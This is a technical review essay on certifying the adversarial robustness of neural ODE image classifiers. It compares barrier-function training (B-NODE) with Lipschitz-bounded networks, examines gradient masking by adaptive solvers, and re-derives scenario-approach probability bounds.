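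How the bound is computed matters as much. The simplest method multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the layers, and adds them where a layer has parallel branches. This can overestimate the constant of a function such as x − ReLU(x), where ReLU(x) is x for positive x and zero otherwise. The function's slope is 1 for negative x and 0 for positive x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but adding the constants of the two terms gives 2. Fazlyab and colleagues first split the ReLU into x/2 + |x|/2, so that the function becomes x/2 − |x|/2 and the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. These reductions accumulate in deep networks. The average constant for pairs of digits was 64.10 with their method, compared with 266.08 with the simple one.

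Their training loss rewards a large certified radius on correctly classified inputs, and the reward can be shaped to favour inputs with a small radius. So this Lipschitz method also concentrates on vulnerable points, as Yang and colleagues recommend. It certified 64.16% of CIFAR-10 test images at an ℓ2 limit of 36/255 and classified 74.82% of clean images correctly. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in many more classes, it certified 17.98%, compared with 23.4% for an earlier method. The number of class pairs is also a practical obstacle, since it rises from 45 for ten classes to 499,500 for a thousand.

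One real difference from a barrier function remains. A Lipschitz constant limits rises in the margin as well as falls. Suppose that a perturbation moves the starting margin h by its own length, and that the margin then follows

ḣ = 0 if h ≤ 1, and ḣ = 2.303(h − 1) if h > 1

Inputs with a starting margin of 1 or less keep that margin, while a starting margin of 1.1 grows to 2 in one time unit. The final margin therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 10, even in the smallest neighbourhood of h = 1, which gives a certified radius of 0.1. The true radius is again 1, and the barrier condition proves it because the stretching only moves inputs away from the boundary.

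It is less clear that this does any harm in practice, because a network trained under a Lipschitz limit could leave out the useless stretch. For any two-class classifier, the signed distance from the input to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, gives the same decisions as the original classifier. It has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its absolute value is the exact robust radius at every input. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), describes classifiers built on this idea and cites a proof that residual networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can approximate any scalar function with that property on a bounded region. The limit on the margin therefore doesn't exclude any robust two-class decision rule, though it may still make a good one harder to find by training.

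The same reasoning answers much of the objection about similar inputs that need different outputs. If two inputs of different classes are less than 2ε apart, some point lies within ε of both and would have to be assigned both classes. No method, including a barrier function, can therefore make a classifier robust with radius ε at both inputs.

Yang and colleagues' training does not fully follow their principle either. Besides the penalty for violating the barrier condition, their loss has a term that penalises |ḣ| above a small tolerance, whether the margin is falling or rising, so it would also penalise the harmless growth in the last example. They include this term because they check the barrier condition only at sampled final states, and they say it would be unnecessary if they could enforce the condition everywhere. The advantage of penalising only harmful changes is therefore clearer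 in the theory than in the network they trained.

### When restraining everything is the better choice

A barrier function protects one decision. Suppose, in the first example, that a second program reads the same hidden state and acts on whether z₂ is below 1. At x = (1, 0), a perturbation of 0.1 in x₂ moves z₂ to 1 and changes this program's action. The Lipschitz radius of 0.1, which was ten times too small for the first decision, is exactly right for the second. It also covers every other decision whose boundary is at least 1 away from the final state, including decisions not considered during training. This is useful for a network that supplies features to several other systems.

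Other applications have no natural safe set. Brau and colleagues describe simulations of analogue audio circuits in which a network replaces a nonlinear component and the computation repeats until it settles. The computation is sure to settle only if the repeated map is a contraction, so growth in any direction is a problem. They also describe image reconstruction, where a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 scores how far a candidate image is from realistic ones. This score is continuous, and no particular value separates right from wrong.

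Proofs also take much less computation with a Lipschitz bound. If L bounds the Lipschitz constant of the scores in the ℓ2 norm, then the margin divided by √2·L is a certified radius, and computing the margin takes a single run of the network. This certificate doesn't require the true label, because it proves that the predicted class stays the same whether or not it is correct. A barrier certificate, by contrast, has to establish an inequality at infinitely many states. FI-ODE, a neural ODE trained and then verified for forward invariance, still needed a Lipschitz limit to do this.

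A large margin proves little about robustness unless we also know how fast it can change with the input. On one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues found that an ordinary 56-layer residual network had a margin of 10.2, which disappeared within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

### Certified accuracies in 2026

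Older Lipschitz-bounded networks were small and did poorly on large sets of photographs. The main technical problem was that the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually far too high a bound on the network's constant, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the direction that the next layer stretches most. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem, since they preserve the length of every vector and their product does too. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds networks from orthogonal matrices, shifts of the image features by one position, and absolute values. None of these operations can increase the distance between two inputs. The optimiser moves the weights along the set of orthogonal matrices, so it needs no penalty to keep them there, and the method scales to two billion parameters.

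Brau and colleagues cite LipNeXt in their October 2026 tutorial but don't rank the existing designs by accuracy. The figures below are from Hu and colleagues. All limits are measured in the ℓ2 norm, and "generated images" means extra training images from a diffusion model.

| Test set | ℓ2 limit | Correct on clean images | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 85.0% | 43.3% |
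| CIFAR-10, with generated images | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, with generated images | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 57.4% | 44.1% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The two ImageNet rows come from separately trained models, and the one with the larger limit has 16 percentage points lower clean accuracy. The best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison had a certified accuracy of 14.2% on ImageNet at ε = 1.

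An ℓ2 perturbation of length 36/255 is small, changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by about two thirds of a step on the 0–255 scale if spread evenly. Changing every value by the full ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length about twelve times as large, so the 73.2% here is not comparable with the 35.84% that Melis and colleagues certified with interval bounds at that ℓ∞ limit.

Larger networks and more training data both raise certified accuracy, though not in every case. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2%, but lowered it at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting on a small dataset, and add generated images to counter them. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% certified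 accuracy, so each further gain of that size would require twice as much data. Transformers, the design behind current language models, are harder to certify because their standard attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

A certificate also depends on correct mathematics and correct code, and researchers have found errors in both. Pauli and colleagues found an error in the most accurate version of an earlier bounding method. It accepted arbitrarily small values as upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant of a small network that approximates a cosine, whose slope reaches 1. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check that exposed exploitable flaws in the reference code for GloRo, another certification method. In one demonstration, the code certified a model as robust on 98.42%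 of handwritten digits at an ℓ2 limit of 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that distance. Such errors can also come from a common algorithm for computing a matrix's largest stretch, which approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, L is too small and the certified radius is too large. Algorithms that approach the value from above avoid this error.

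## Training the network and the barrier together

A certificate needs a flow that satisfies the barrier condition, and ordinary training does nothing to produce one. Yang and colleagues begin with the problem they would ideally solve. Over all weights θ and all barrier functions h_y, one for each class, they minimise the usual classification loss on the training images under four constraints:

- each h_y is continuous, and differentiable almost everywhere;
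- the safe set of h_y lies inside C_y, the region where class y has the highest score;
- for every training image, the safe set contains all the correct final states that an allowed perturbation can produce;
- for every training image, ḣ_y ≥ −α(h_y) on all reachable states.

This problem is too hard to solve directly because the search runs over functions and the last constraint is really infinitely many constraints, one for each reachable state. Control theorists can handle such constraints rigorously with sum-of-squares programming, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squared polynomials. However, the computation required grows steeply with the number of variables. For a polynomial of degree four, the method must find a square matrix with 2,145 rows if the hidden state has 64 values, and one with 308,505 rows if it has 784, the number of pixels in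 an image of a handwritten digit.

The problem may also have no solution, because no classifier can be robust at two images of different classes if allowed perturbations can turn both into the same image. A practical method has to allow some violations and weigh them against each other.

### From constraints to penalties

Yang and colleagues fix the barrier h to be the classification margin, so they don't have to search over functions. The first three constraints then hold for any weights. The margin uses the readout matrix W, so "jointly learned" means that the network and the barrier share one set of weights, and h needs no second network or separate fitting step.

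Sharing the weights keeps the barrier consistent with the classifier, but it also limits training to one candidate barrier. Suppose a flow lowers an image's margin from 1 to 0.3 by time 1 and then holds it there. The state never comes near an error, but with α(h) = h the barrier condition lets the margin fall only to 1/e ≈ 0.37 in that time. A different barrier function might certify this flow, but since training can't switch to one, it changes the flow instead.

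The training procedure keeps the barrier condition but checks it on a finite sample of perturbed images, adding a penalty to the loss wherever the sample violates it. It checks each image only at its final state z(T), not along the path that leads there.

### Random and adversarial samples

One way to get the sample is to draw perturbations at random. Yang and colleagues expect that enough random draws will bring the sampled set close to the full reachable set. This is reasonable in two dimensions but not for images. Suppose a linear score on a 784-pixel digit has weights of equal size, and each pixel moves up or down by ε at random. The chance that the score moves even half as far as it would under the worst perturbation is below 10⁻⁴². Training would need more than 10⁴² draws per image, on average, to include one such case.

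The alternative is to run an attack such as PGD against the current network and keep the clean image along with the perturbed images the attack finds. These samples concentrate where errors are likely, and according to the letter, the condition is most likely to fail there too. But PGD maximises classification loss, which usually means a low margin h, while the condition fails where h + ḣ is negative. For example, PGD would select a state where h is steady at 0.1 over one where h is 0.3 and falling at a rate of 1, although only the second violates the condition. An attack that maximised −ḣ − h would fit the purpose better.

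Their loss allows a mixture of random and adversarial samples.

### The four terms of the loss

The quantity that training minimises is

L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + λ₃L₃

Write [a]₊ for a if a is positive and for zero otherwise. With h and ḣ taken at the final state of each sample, the terms are

| Term | Contribution of one sample | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| L₀ | the usual classification loss, such as cross-entropy | clean |
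| L₁ | [ε₁ − h]₊ | perturbed |
| L₂ | [ε₂ − h − ḣ]₊ | clean and perturbed |
| L₃ | [\|ḣ\| − ε₃]₊ | clean and perturbed |

L₁ penalises a perturbed image whose margin is below ε₁, even if the network still classifies it correctly. On adversarial samples, this is a form of adversarial training and does not involve flows. L₂ contains the barrier condition and is zero when ḣ ≥ −(h − ε₂), where ε₂ makes the condition slightly stricter than ḣ ≥ −h. L₃ limits how fast the margin may change in either direction at readout.

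For illustration, let ε₁ = ε₂ = 0.1 and ε₃ = 0.2. These values are not from the letter.

| Final state | h | ḣ | L₁ | L₂ | L₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image, margin falling | 0.6 | −0.5 | not applied | 0 | 0.3 |
| Perturbed, near the boundary and falling | 0.05 | −0.5 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.3 |
| Perturbed, near the boundary and rising | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Perturbed, misclassified and rising slowly | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |

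L₂ treats the second and third rows very differently, as it should if only harmful changes are to be penalised, while L₃ treats them alike. L₂ and L₃ conflict in the last row, because L₂ would be zero only if the margin rose at a rate of at least 0.4, but L₃ penalises any rate above 0.2.

L₂ often penalizes only samples that the other two losses already penalize. If a sample has h ≥ ε₁ and |ḣ| ≤ ε₃, then h + ḣ ≥ ε₁ − ε₃, so L₂ is zero when ε₁ ≥ ε₂ + ε₃. With such settings, the barrier term is nonzero only for samples that are too close to the boundary or whose margin is changing too fast.

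The margins ε are meaningful only relative to the size of W. Multiplying W by ten multiplies h and ḣ by ten without changing any prediction, so training with L₁ alone would favor inflating W. L₃ counteracts this. When both terms are zero on a sample, the ratio |ḣ|/h, which is unaffected by scaling W, is at most ε₃/ε₁.

The letter describes the λ's as regularisation coefficients that can be regarded as Lagrange multipliers. A method that updates the multipliers would keep raising them while a constraint is violated. With fixed λ's, training can end with some violations left if removing them would raise the other loss terms by more than it lowers the penalty for the violations.

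The penalty checks only the final state, where ḣ describes motion that never takes place because the network reads its answer at time T. The penalty can still help, because f_θ does not depend on time, so a trajectory that passes through the same state earlier follows the same flow. But it does not check regions that trajectories cross early and where none of them ends. These include the starting states, where the margin most needs to rise if an image begins outside C_y.

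### One training step

A training step with adversarial samples goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of images x with their correct classes y.
2. Attack the current network at each image to get one or more perturbed copies x + δ within the allowed size.
3. Apply the input layer φ to every clean and perturbed image, and run the flow to time T.
4. At each final state, compute the scores Wz(T), find the highest-scoring wrong class k*, and subtract its score from that of class y to get h.
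5. Evaluate f_θ once more at z(T) and compute ḣ = (W_y − W_k*)·f_θ(z(T)).
6. Add up the four terms.
7. Differentiate the sum with respect to θ and W, either through the solver's steps or by solving a second differential equation backwards in time, and move the weights a small distance downhill.

With random samples, step 2 becomes a draw of random noise. The barrier adds little computation, only one extra evaluation of f_θ per sample. Most of the added computation comes from the attack. A 40-step PGD attack, which Yang and colleagues use for one of their datasets, runs the flow forwards and differentiates through it 40 times for every image.

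### The reverse-time attack

Yang and colleagues add L₃ because of an attack that exploits the flow itself. Suppose an image's trajectory enters the correct region shortly before the readout at time T. A small delay would leave it outside the region at the readout. To cause this delay, the attacker runs the flow backwards from z(0) for a short time δt and starts from the resulting state, z(−δt). Because f_θ does not depend on time, running the flow forward from there for time T ends at z(T − δt), where the original trajectory was just before the readout.

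In the flow ż = 3z with margin h = z − 1 and T = 1, an input that starts at z(0) = 0.055 ends at 1.105, with h ≈ 0.105 and ḣ ≈ 3.31. (A second hidden value, fixed at 1, can supply the constant in h.) This input satisfies L₁ and L₂ with the values above. Running the flow backwards from z(0) for δt = 0.04 gives a new start of 0.0488, which ends at 0.980, outside the safe set. A change of 0.006 at the start therefore removes a margin seventeen times as large. Of the three added terms, only L₃ penalises this input, and the penalty is heavy because the margin is changing at more than sixteen times the allowed rate.

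The delay an attacker needs is roughly h/|ḣ|, so a large ε₁ and a small ε₃ make this delay long. The size of the input change that produces it also depends on the flow's initial speed, which no term of the loss limits. When the flow starts slowly, as in this example, a small input change produces a long delay. TisODE penalises motion after the readout, which addresses the opposite case, where the perturbed state is further along the trajectory.

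The letter claims that L₃ would be unnecessary if the barrier condition held on every reachable state. This is true for trajectories that start inside the safe set but can fail for others. For example, if the margin h follows ḣ = −2h + 0.2, a trajectory that starts at −0.6 reaches 0.005 at time 1 and gives the correct answer, while one that starts at −0.65 reaches −0.0015 and gives the wrong answer. Both satisfy the barrier condition ḣ ≥ −h throughout, and the second trajectory passes through −0.6 after 0.035 time units.

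The attack also requires control over the flow's starting state. If an input layer φ comes before the flow, the attacker controls only the image, and there may be no allowed perturbation δ for which φ(x + δ) equals z(−δt). A network with a large feature extractor before a short flow is therefore less exposed to this attack.

### What the trained networks did

Yang and colleagues first trained their network, B-NODE, on two classes of points in the plane, and drew 30 perturbed inputs uniformly within a radius of 1.2 around each point. B-NODE and an ordinary neural ODE both classified all the original points correctly. The ordinary network carried some of the perturbed inputs across the decision boundary, and in some cases running its flow for longer also produced wrong answers. B-NODE's output regions were long, thin and nearly parallel to the boundary, and none of them crossed it.

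The barrier condition should produce that shape, since motion along the boundary does no harm. The perturbed inputs fill round discs and the outputs are elongated, so the letter reverses the terms when it describes this as turning anisotropic perturbations into isotropic ones. The output regions were also generally smaller than the ordinary network's, so training had reduced changes overall as well as redirecting them. Even in two dimensions, 30 samples can miss a problem. If 5% of a disc led to errors, all 30 samples would miss that part about 21% of the time.

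The next tests used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In the Gaussian noise test, which used ten random perturbations of each image, the ordinary neural ODE stayed accurate under mild noise but lost much of its accuracy as the variance grew. B-NODE was more robust. The PGD test compared B-NODE with four other neural ODEs of the same architecture: an ordinary one, one trained on both clean and perturbed images, TisODE, and one trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that also penalises any difference between the network's outputs on a clean image and on its attacked copy. All five lost accuracy as the attack radius grew, but B-NODE lost much less than the others.

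The perturbations in these tests were fairly small. The largest PGD radius for digits in the letter's discussion is 0.05. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a fifth of the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used on the same kind of image in 2014.

On FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the hidden state was a two-dimensional array and the flow used convolutions. Every network except the ordinary one was trained on adversarial examples from 40 steps of PGD at ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the flow started from features computed by a pretrained convolutional network. The accuracies on clean images were as follows.

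| Network | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural ODE | 85.36% | 89.68% |
| Trained on adversarial examples | 82.10% | not given |
| TRADES | 83.24% | 90.48% |
| B-NODE | 82.68% | 89.16% |

B-NODE did best under attack on both datasets, though Yang and colleagues note that its accuracy was much lower than on clean images. The comparison with TRADES matters most for their main argument, because TRADES penalises all output changes and B-NODE is meant to penalise only harmful ones. If penalising harmless changes reduced accuracy, B-NODE should classify clean images better than TRADES, but it did slightly worse on both datasets. It did better only under attack, so the tests support the method more than they support this explanation of why it works.

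The CIFAR-10 result is hard to attribute to the flow. TRADES usually lowers clean accuracy considerably. Huang and colleagues used it to train residual networks on CIFAR-10, and those networks classified between 74% and 83% of clean images correctly. Here the network trained with TRADES had higher clean accuracy than the ordinary network, possibly because a feature extractor pretrained on clean images did most of the classification and training changed mainly the flow after it. Such an extractor can amplify a small perturbation before the flow begins, and if it maps two images to the same hidden state, no flow can separate them.

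Finally, they trained four networks on digits, with and without the barrier loss and with and without perturbed training images. Even without perturbed images, the barrier loss improved robustness under every attack, by up to 15% at a PGD radius of 0.05. The network trained with both was the most robust. Without perturbed images, L₁ presumably has nothing to act on, so the gain must come from L₂ and L₃ on clean images. This is good evidence that the added terms do more than repeat adversarial training. But the experiment switches L₂ and L₃ on and off together, so we can't tell whether the barrier condition or the plain limit on |ḣ| produced the gain.

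### Neural ODEs can hide their gradients

All of these results are counts of images that the network still classifies correctly under attack, but the adaptive solvers that Huang and colleagues studied can make attacks fail even when the network isn't robust. One of these solvers, DOPRI5, computes each step with two formulas of different accuracy and uses the difference between their results as an error estimate, scaled so that 1 is the largest acceptable value. It then multiplies the step length by about (1/error)^(1/5). A small change in the input changes the error estimate, which changes the step length and therefore the points at which the solver evaluates the flow.

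During a PGD attack on an ordinary neural ODE with an error tolerance of 0.1, the solver covered the interval from 0 to 1 in two steps. The point between these steps moved from 0.262 after one attack step to 0.244 after 1,000, so PGD was following the gradient of a computation that kept changing slightly. Tightening the tolerance to 0.001 lowered the accuracy after 20 attack steps from 42.69% to 36.19%. A less accurate solver shouldn't make a network more robust, so this result also suggests that the looser tolerance distorted the gradients.

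Two networks, SONet and SOBlock, were originally designed for stability. In SONet every block is a flow whose weight matrices make it provably stable, while in SOBlock only the first layer is such a flow. Both were trained only on clean images. Under a 20-step PGD attack, both were more accurate than a residual network trained with TRADES, but with 1,000 steps only SOBlock was. Both did far worse than the TRADES network under two other attacks, CW and SPSA. CW, named after Carlini and Wagner, follows a different loss whose gradients are more reliable. SPSA uses no gradients and estimates the direction from random trials. All results are for CIFAR-10 at ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 0.031.

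| Network | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.36% | 61.62% | 24.25% | 11.20% | 15.10% |
| SOBlock | 91.57% | 62.35% | 55.43% | 0% | 11.68% |
| Residual network with TRADES | 76.29% | 45.24% | 44.70% | 39.77% | 65.97% |

An attack without gradients has less information than PGD, so it should normally do less damage. It does less than PGD against the TRADES network but far more against SOBlock. A gradient-free attack doing more damage than PGD is a useful sign of hidden gradients in any network, because checking for it requires no knowledge of the solver.

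Yang and colleagues cite this warning and add two attacks on digits, presenting the results of both as evidence that the defence is effective. AutoPGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step sizes. Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to an error. Square Attack is the more informative of the two because it doesn't use gradients, while AutoPGD does and can fail in the same way as PGD.

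Later measurements on other neural ODEs show how much the choice of attack can matter. In *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness*, Luo, Zou and Huang (2025) compared several networks trained for stability on clean images, including their own Zubov-Net but not B-NODE. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10 at ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16/255. For three of them they also ran AutoAttack, which combines several attacks and counts an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every one.

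| Network | Clean | PGD | AutoPGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proj-NODE | 90.03% | 56.77% | 54.14% | 16.89% | 3.31% |
| LyaNet | 88.34% | 55.16% | 52.37% | 16.15% | 4.32% |
| Zubov-Net | 91.29% | 59.37% | 57.81% | 24.91% | 6.84% |

AutoPGD found hardly any errors that PGD had missed, but Square Attack found many, and the attacks combined caused errors on almost every image. The solver can't fully explain why PGD missed so many errors, because an ordinary ResNet-18 with no solver also kept 51.97% accuracy under PGD in this comparison. A single gradient step of the same total size reduced its accuracy to 30.99%. PGD's ten steps should lower accuracy at least as much as one step does, so this PGD attack was probably badly tuned as well.

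These figures don't carry over directly to B-NODE, which trained on adversarial examples and faced smaller perturbations on easier images. In Luo and colleagues' tests, networks trained with three standard adversarial methods kept between 12% and 25% accuracy under AutoAttack. If Square Attack had enough trials, B-NODE's results under it show that hidden gradients don't explain all of its robustness, but not how much accuracy would remain under a full combination of attacks. The letter doesn't name the solver used in its tests, and a fixed-step solver would remove this source of hidden gradients. Repeating the attacks with a fixed-step solver and adding CW would resolve most of the uncertainty about B-NODE's robustness.

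### Follow-ups and related training methods

No independent replication of B-NODE seems to exist. As of May 2026, the publication record of Yang and colleagues' letter listed five citations in Scopus, a database of academic papers. The survey *Understanding the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Neural Networks through Differential Equations* (2026) reports that using a barrier condition as a penalty in the loss improves the robustness of neural ODEs on various datasets, but it bases this on published results and does not retest them.

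Zubov-Net is a separate method, but it takes joint training further. It gives each class i a target state c_i and a learned function V_i that is zero at c_i and positive elsewhere. The classifier converts this to U_i = 1 − e^(−V_i) and chooses the class with the lowest U_i, so the function that is meant to certify the network is again the classifier. Training penalises violations of Zubov's equation,

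U̇_i = −Φ·(1 − U_i)

where Φ is positive everywhere except at the target states. The equation makes U_i fall along the flow at a prescribed rate. Luo and colleagues check it at ten points along each trajectory, and then move each point a few gradient steps towards a larger violation and check it there too. B-NODE's training does neither. The extra checks, together with a term that keeps the classes apart, raised the time per training epoch from 35.4 seconds for an ordinary neural ODE to 48.7.

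The added loss terms improved accuracy modestly. Averaged over ten kinds of noise and attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 67.05% with all terms, 65.69% without the penalty on Zubov's equation, and 64.53% with the classification losses alone. In a version without the term that keeps classes apart, replacing the equation with an inequality, which lets U_i fall faster than prescribed, lowered the average from 65.72% to 64.33%, although the flow moved towards the target states faster. The barrier condition is also an inequality, so this is weak evidence that a stronger pull towards safety doesn't always make a classifier more robust. Half of each average comes from gradient attacks, including the doubtful PGD test, so differences of one or two points deserve little weight.

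Luo and colleagues also derive a certified radius, which holds if the penalty on Zubov's equation is exactly zero everywhere. They prove that a zero penalty would make the regions U_i < 1 disjoint for different classes. But V_i is finite in their classifier, so U_i is below 1 at every state, and the region for every class is the whole space. The penalty therefore cannot be zero everywhere. They leave the case of an approximately minimised penalty to future work.

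Other work trains with bounds instead of samples. *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (2023) presents GAINS, a method that also handles the solver directly. An adaptive solver can choose any step size, so a region of inputs can lead to infinitely many sequences of steps. GAINS allows only a discrete set of step sizes, so the possible sequences form a graph. It then computes linear bounds on the hidden state along all paths through the graph in polynomial time. The guarantee covers every allowed ℓ∞ perturbation and the solver's errors, and it does not depend on whether an attack can follow the gradient.

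## Guarantees estimated from samples

Barrier training checks only a few perturbed copies of each training image, so it leaves out other perturbations of those images and all images outside the training set. Yang and colleagues address unseen images with the scenario approach, which uses a finite random sample to bound the probability that a condition fails on a new case. They rely on an assumption for unseen perturbations.

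### The scenario approach

Suppose a town measures the river on N randomly chosen days and builds a flood wall as high as the highest reading. Let q be the level that the river exceeds on a share ε of all days. The wall is lower than q only if all N readings were below q, which has probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. With N = 459 and ε = 0.01, this is just under 0.01, so the town can be 99% confident that the river will exceed the wall on at most 1% of days. The town doesn't need to know how river levels are distributed, but the readings must be independent and future days must follow the same distribution.

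The bound is this strong because a single reading fixes the height of the wall. A design with more adjustable numbers usually depends on more of the data. In a convex optimisation problem with d adjustable numbers, at most d samples support the solution, so that removing any one of them would change it. An engineer can therefore compute a bound before collecting any data.

This limit doesn't help with a neural network, because training one isn't a convex problem and the network has far more weights than there are training images. The "wait-and-judge" form of the approach computes the bound after the solution is found. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) explains that the name refers to waiting for the solution and then judging it by counting the samples that support it. The original theorem, which *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario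 Optimization* (2019) restates, assumed that the supporting samples alone would reproduce the solution. Campi and Garatti (2023) removed that assumption in *Compression, Generalization and Learning*. They consider any rule that selects a subset of the data from which the result can be rebuilt, and use the size of that subset to bound the risk.

For example, a rubber band stretched around pins on a board touches only the outermost pins, and removing the others doesn't change its shape. The number of pins it touches is known only once the pins are in place, but that number then bounds the chance that a new pin lands outside the band.

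### The theorem for barrier-trained networks

Theorem 2 of Yang and colleagues applies this idea to a network trained on n images. The robustness probability V is the probability that a new image is classified correctly and meets the barrier condition under every allowed perturbation. The measured robustness rate V̂ is the share of training images that pass the sampled version of this test, which uses the margins from the training loss. The theorem states that, with confidence 1 − β,

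V ≥ V̂ − κ(r)

Here r is the size of a determining set, a group of training images that includes every image that failed the test and that, used alone, produces the same trained network as all n images.

The standard argument for such bounds is short. Pick any r training images and train on those alone. The other n − r images are then new to the network. If the network's true failure rate is above κ, they all pass with a probability of at most (1 − κ)ⁿ⁻ʳ. We don't know in advance which images will form the determining set, so we add up this probability over all possible sets. Writing C(n, r) for the number of ways to choose r images from n, we need

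Σ C(n, r)(1 − κ(r))ⁿ⁻ʳ ≤ β, summed over r from 0 to n − 1

Yang and colleagues divide β equally among the n terms, which gives

κ(r) = 1 − (β / (n·C(n, r)))^(1/(n − r))

and κ(n) = 1. (The theorem's own statement has κ(0) = 1, apparently a slip.)

With n = 2,000 and β = 0.01, there are about 10¹⁷¹ ways to choose r = 100 images. The expression in the outer brackets is then about 10⁻¹⁷⁶, and its 1,900th root is 0.81, so κ is 0.19.

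| Determining images r | Share of the training set | κ(r) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.04 |
| 100 | 5% | 0.19 |
| 200 | 10% | 0.31 |
| 500 | 25% | 0.53 |

Adding more images barely lowers κ if the share of determining images stays the same. At a 5% share, κ is 0.192 for 2,000 images and would be 0.189 for an unlimited number.

### The reported bounds

For a network trained on 2,000 handwritten digits, Yang and colleagues report, with 99% confidence, lower bounds on robust accuracy that fall from 60.70% at a PGD size of 0.01 to 53.44% at 0.05. They rightly call these bounds nontrivial for a learning system of this size, but their claim that the calculation confirms the tightness of the theorem is less convincing.

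Yang and colleagues don't report r, but we can work it out. In a footnote, they take the determining set to be the training images that are not robust, so V̂ = 1 − r/n. The two reported bounds then correspond to 191 and 241 failures, which reproduce both bounds to the last digit. The network passed the test on about 90% and 88% of its training images, so the bounds are 30 and 35 percentage points below the measured rates.

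Much of this gap exists because the formula counts failures twice. The argument above proves V ≥ 1 − κ(r), because r already includes the failures. The formula instead subtracts κ(r) from V̂. Subtracting it from 1 raises the bounds to 70.2% and 65.5% without any new assumption.

A sharper formula raises them further. It requires a property called preference. If the algorithm selects a set T from the data, it must still select T after we delete any of the other data. The second assumption of Theorem 2 implies this property. Campi and Garatti showed that the failure rate is then at most the solution ε of

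C(n, r)(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ʳ = (β/n) · Σ C(m, r)(1 − ε)ᵐ⁻ʳ, summed over m from r to n − 1

*Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* (Paccagnan and Tirlea, 2026) proved that no better bound is possible from preference alone. It constructed cases in which the bound fails with probability arbitrarily close to β. For n = 2,000 and β = 0.01, the failure rate is at most 0.07 at r = 100 and 0.13 at r = 200, less than half of κ in both cases.

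| PGD size | Failures r | Passed the test | Reported bound | 1 − κ(r) | Sharpest bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 191 | 90.45% | 60.70% | 70.2% | 87.9% |
| 0.05 | 241 | 87.95% | 53.44% | 65.5% | 85.1% |

The last column is only about three points below the measured rate, and this difference would shrink towards zero with more data. In *Learning by Compression*, Garatti and Campi (2026) prove that under preference the risk is at most r/n plus a margin proportional to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves the margin. Statistically, Yang and colleagues could therefore have claimed much more than they did. All of these bounds are valid only if the two assumptions hold.

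### From sampled perturbations to all perturbations

Under Assumption 1, a training image that passes the test on its sampled perturbations is robust to every allowed perturbation, which is what a certificate is supposed to prove.

Yang and colleagues suggest that large enough margins will make the assumption true if f_θ is bounded, meaning that the hidden state's speed never exceeds some value M. But two trajectories can then drift as much as 2MT further apart before the readout, and the final margin has to be large enough to allow for that. The flow can raise an image's margin by at most half the required margin. The image would therefore need a positive margin at time 0, so the readout would classify it correctly without any flow.

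A limit on how fast the margin can change with the image is more useful. If this rate is at most K, and every allowed perturbation lies within a distance ρ of a sampled one, then a margin of Kρ at every sample certifies all allowed perturbations. But making ρ small takes many samples. For a 784-pixel digit and an ℓ∞ limit, reducing ρ to half the allowed radius takes 2⁷⁸⁴ samples per image, or about 10²³⁶. With 784 samples or fewer, some allowed perturbation is always at least the full radius from every sample. The perturbed copies then add nothing to the Lipschitz certificate, which needs only the clean image.

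If Assumption 1 fails, we can redefine success as passing the sampled test, and the counting argument still bounds the share of new images that would pass the same test. This is a guarantee about generalisation, but it is no stronger than the attack used in the test. Zubov-Net, for example, classified most images correctly under PGD but almost none under AutoAttack, so a bound of this kind for PGD could have been correct and still given almost no evidence of robustness.

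Even if Assumption 1 is true, some of the gap remains, because V counts images that meet the barrier condition of Theorem 1, which doesn't guarantee a correct answer at the readout. To close it, V would have to count only images that meet the stricter condition along the whole tube of trajectories.

### Which images determine the network

Assumption 2 is that training on the same data always gives the same network, and that removing any images that pass the test leaves this network unchanged. In the experiment with digits, training on only the 191 images that failed the test, without the 1,809 that passed, would therefore have to give exactly the same weights.

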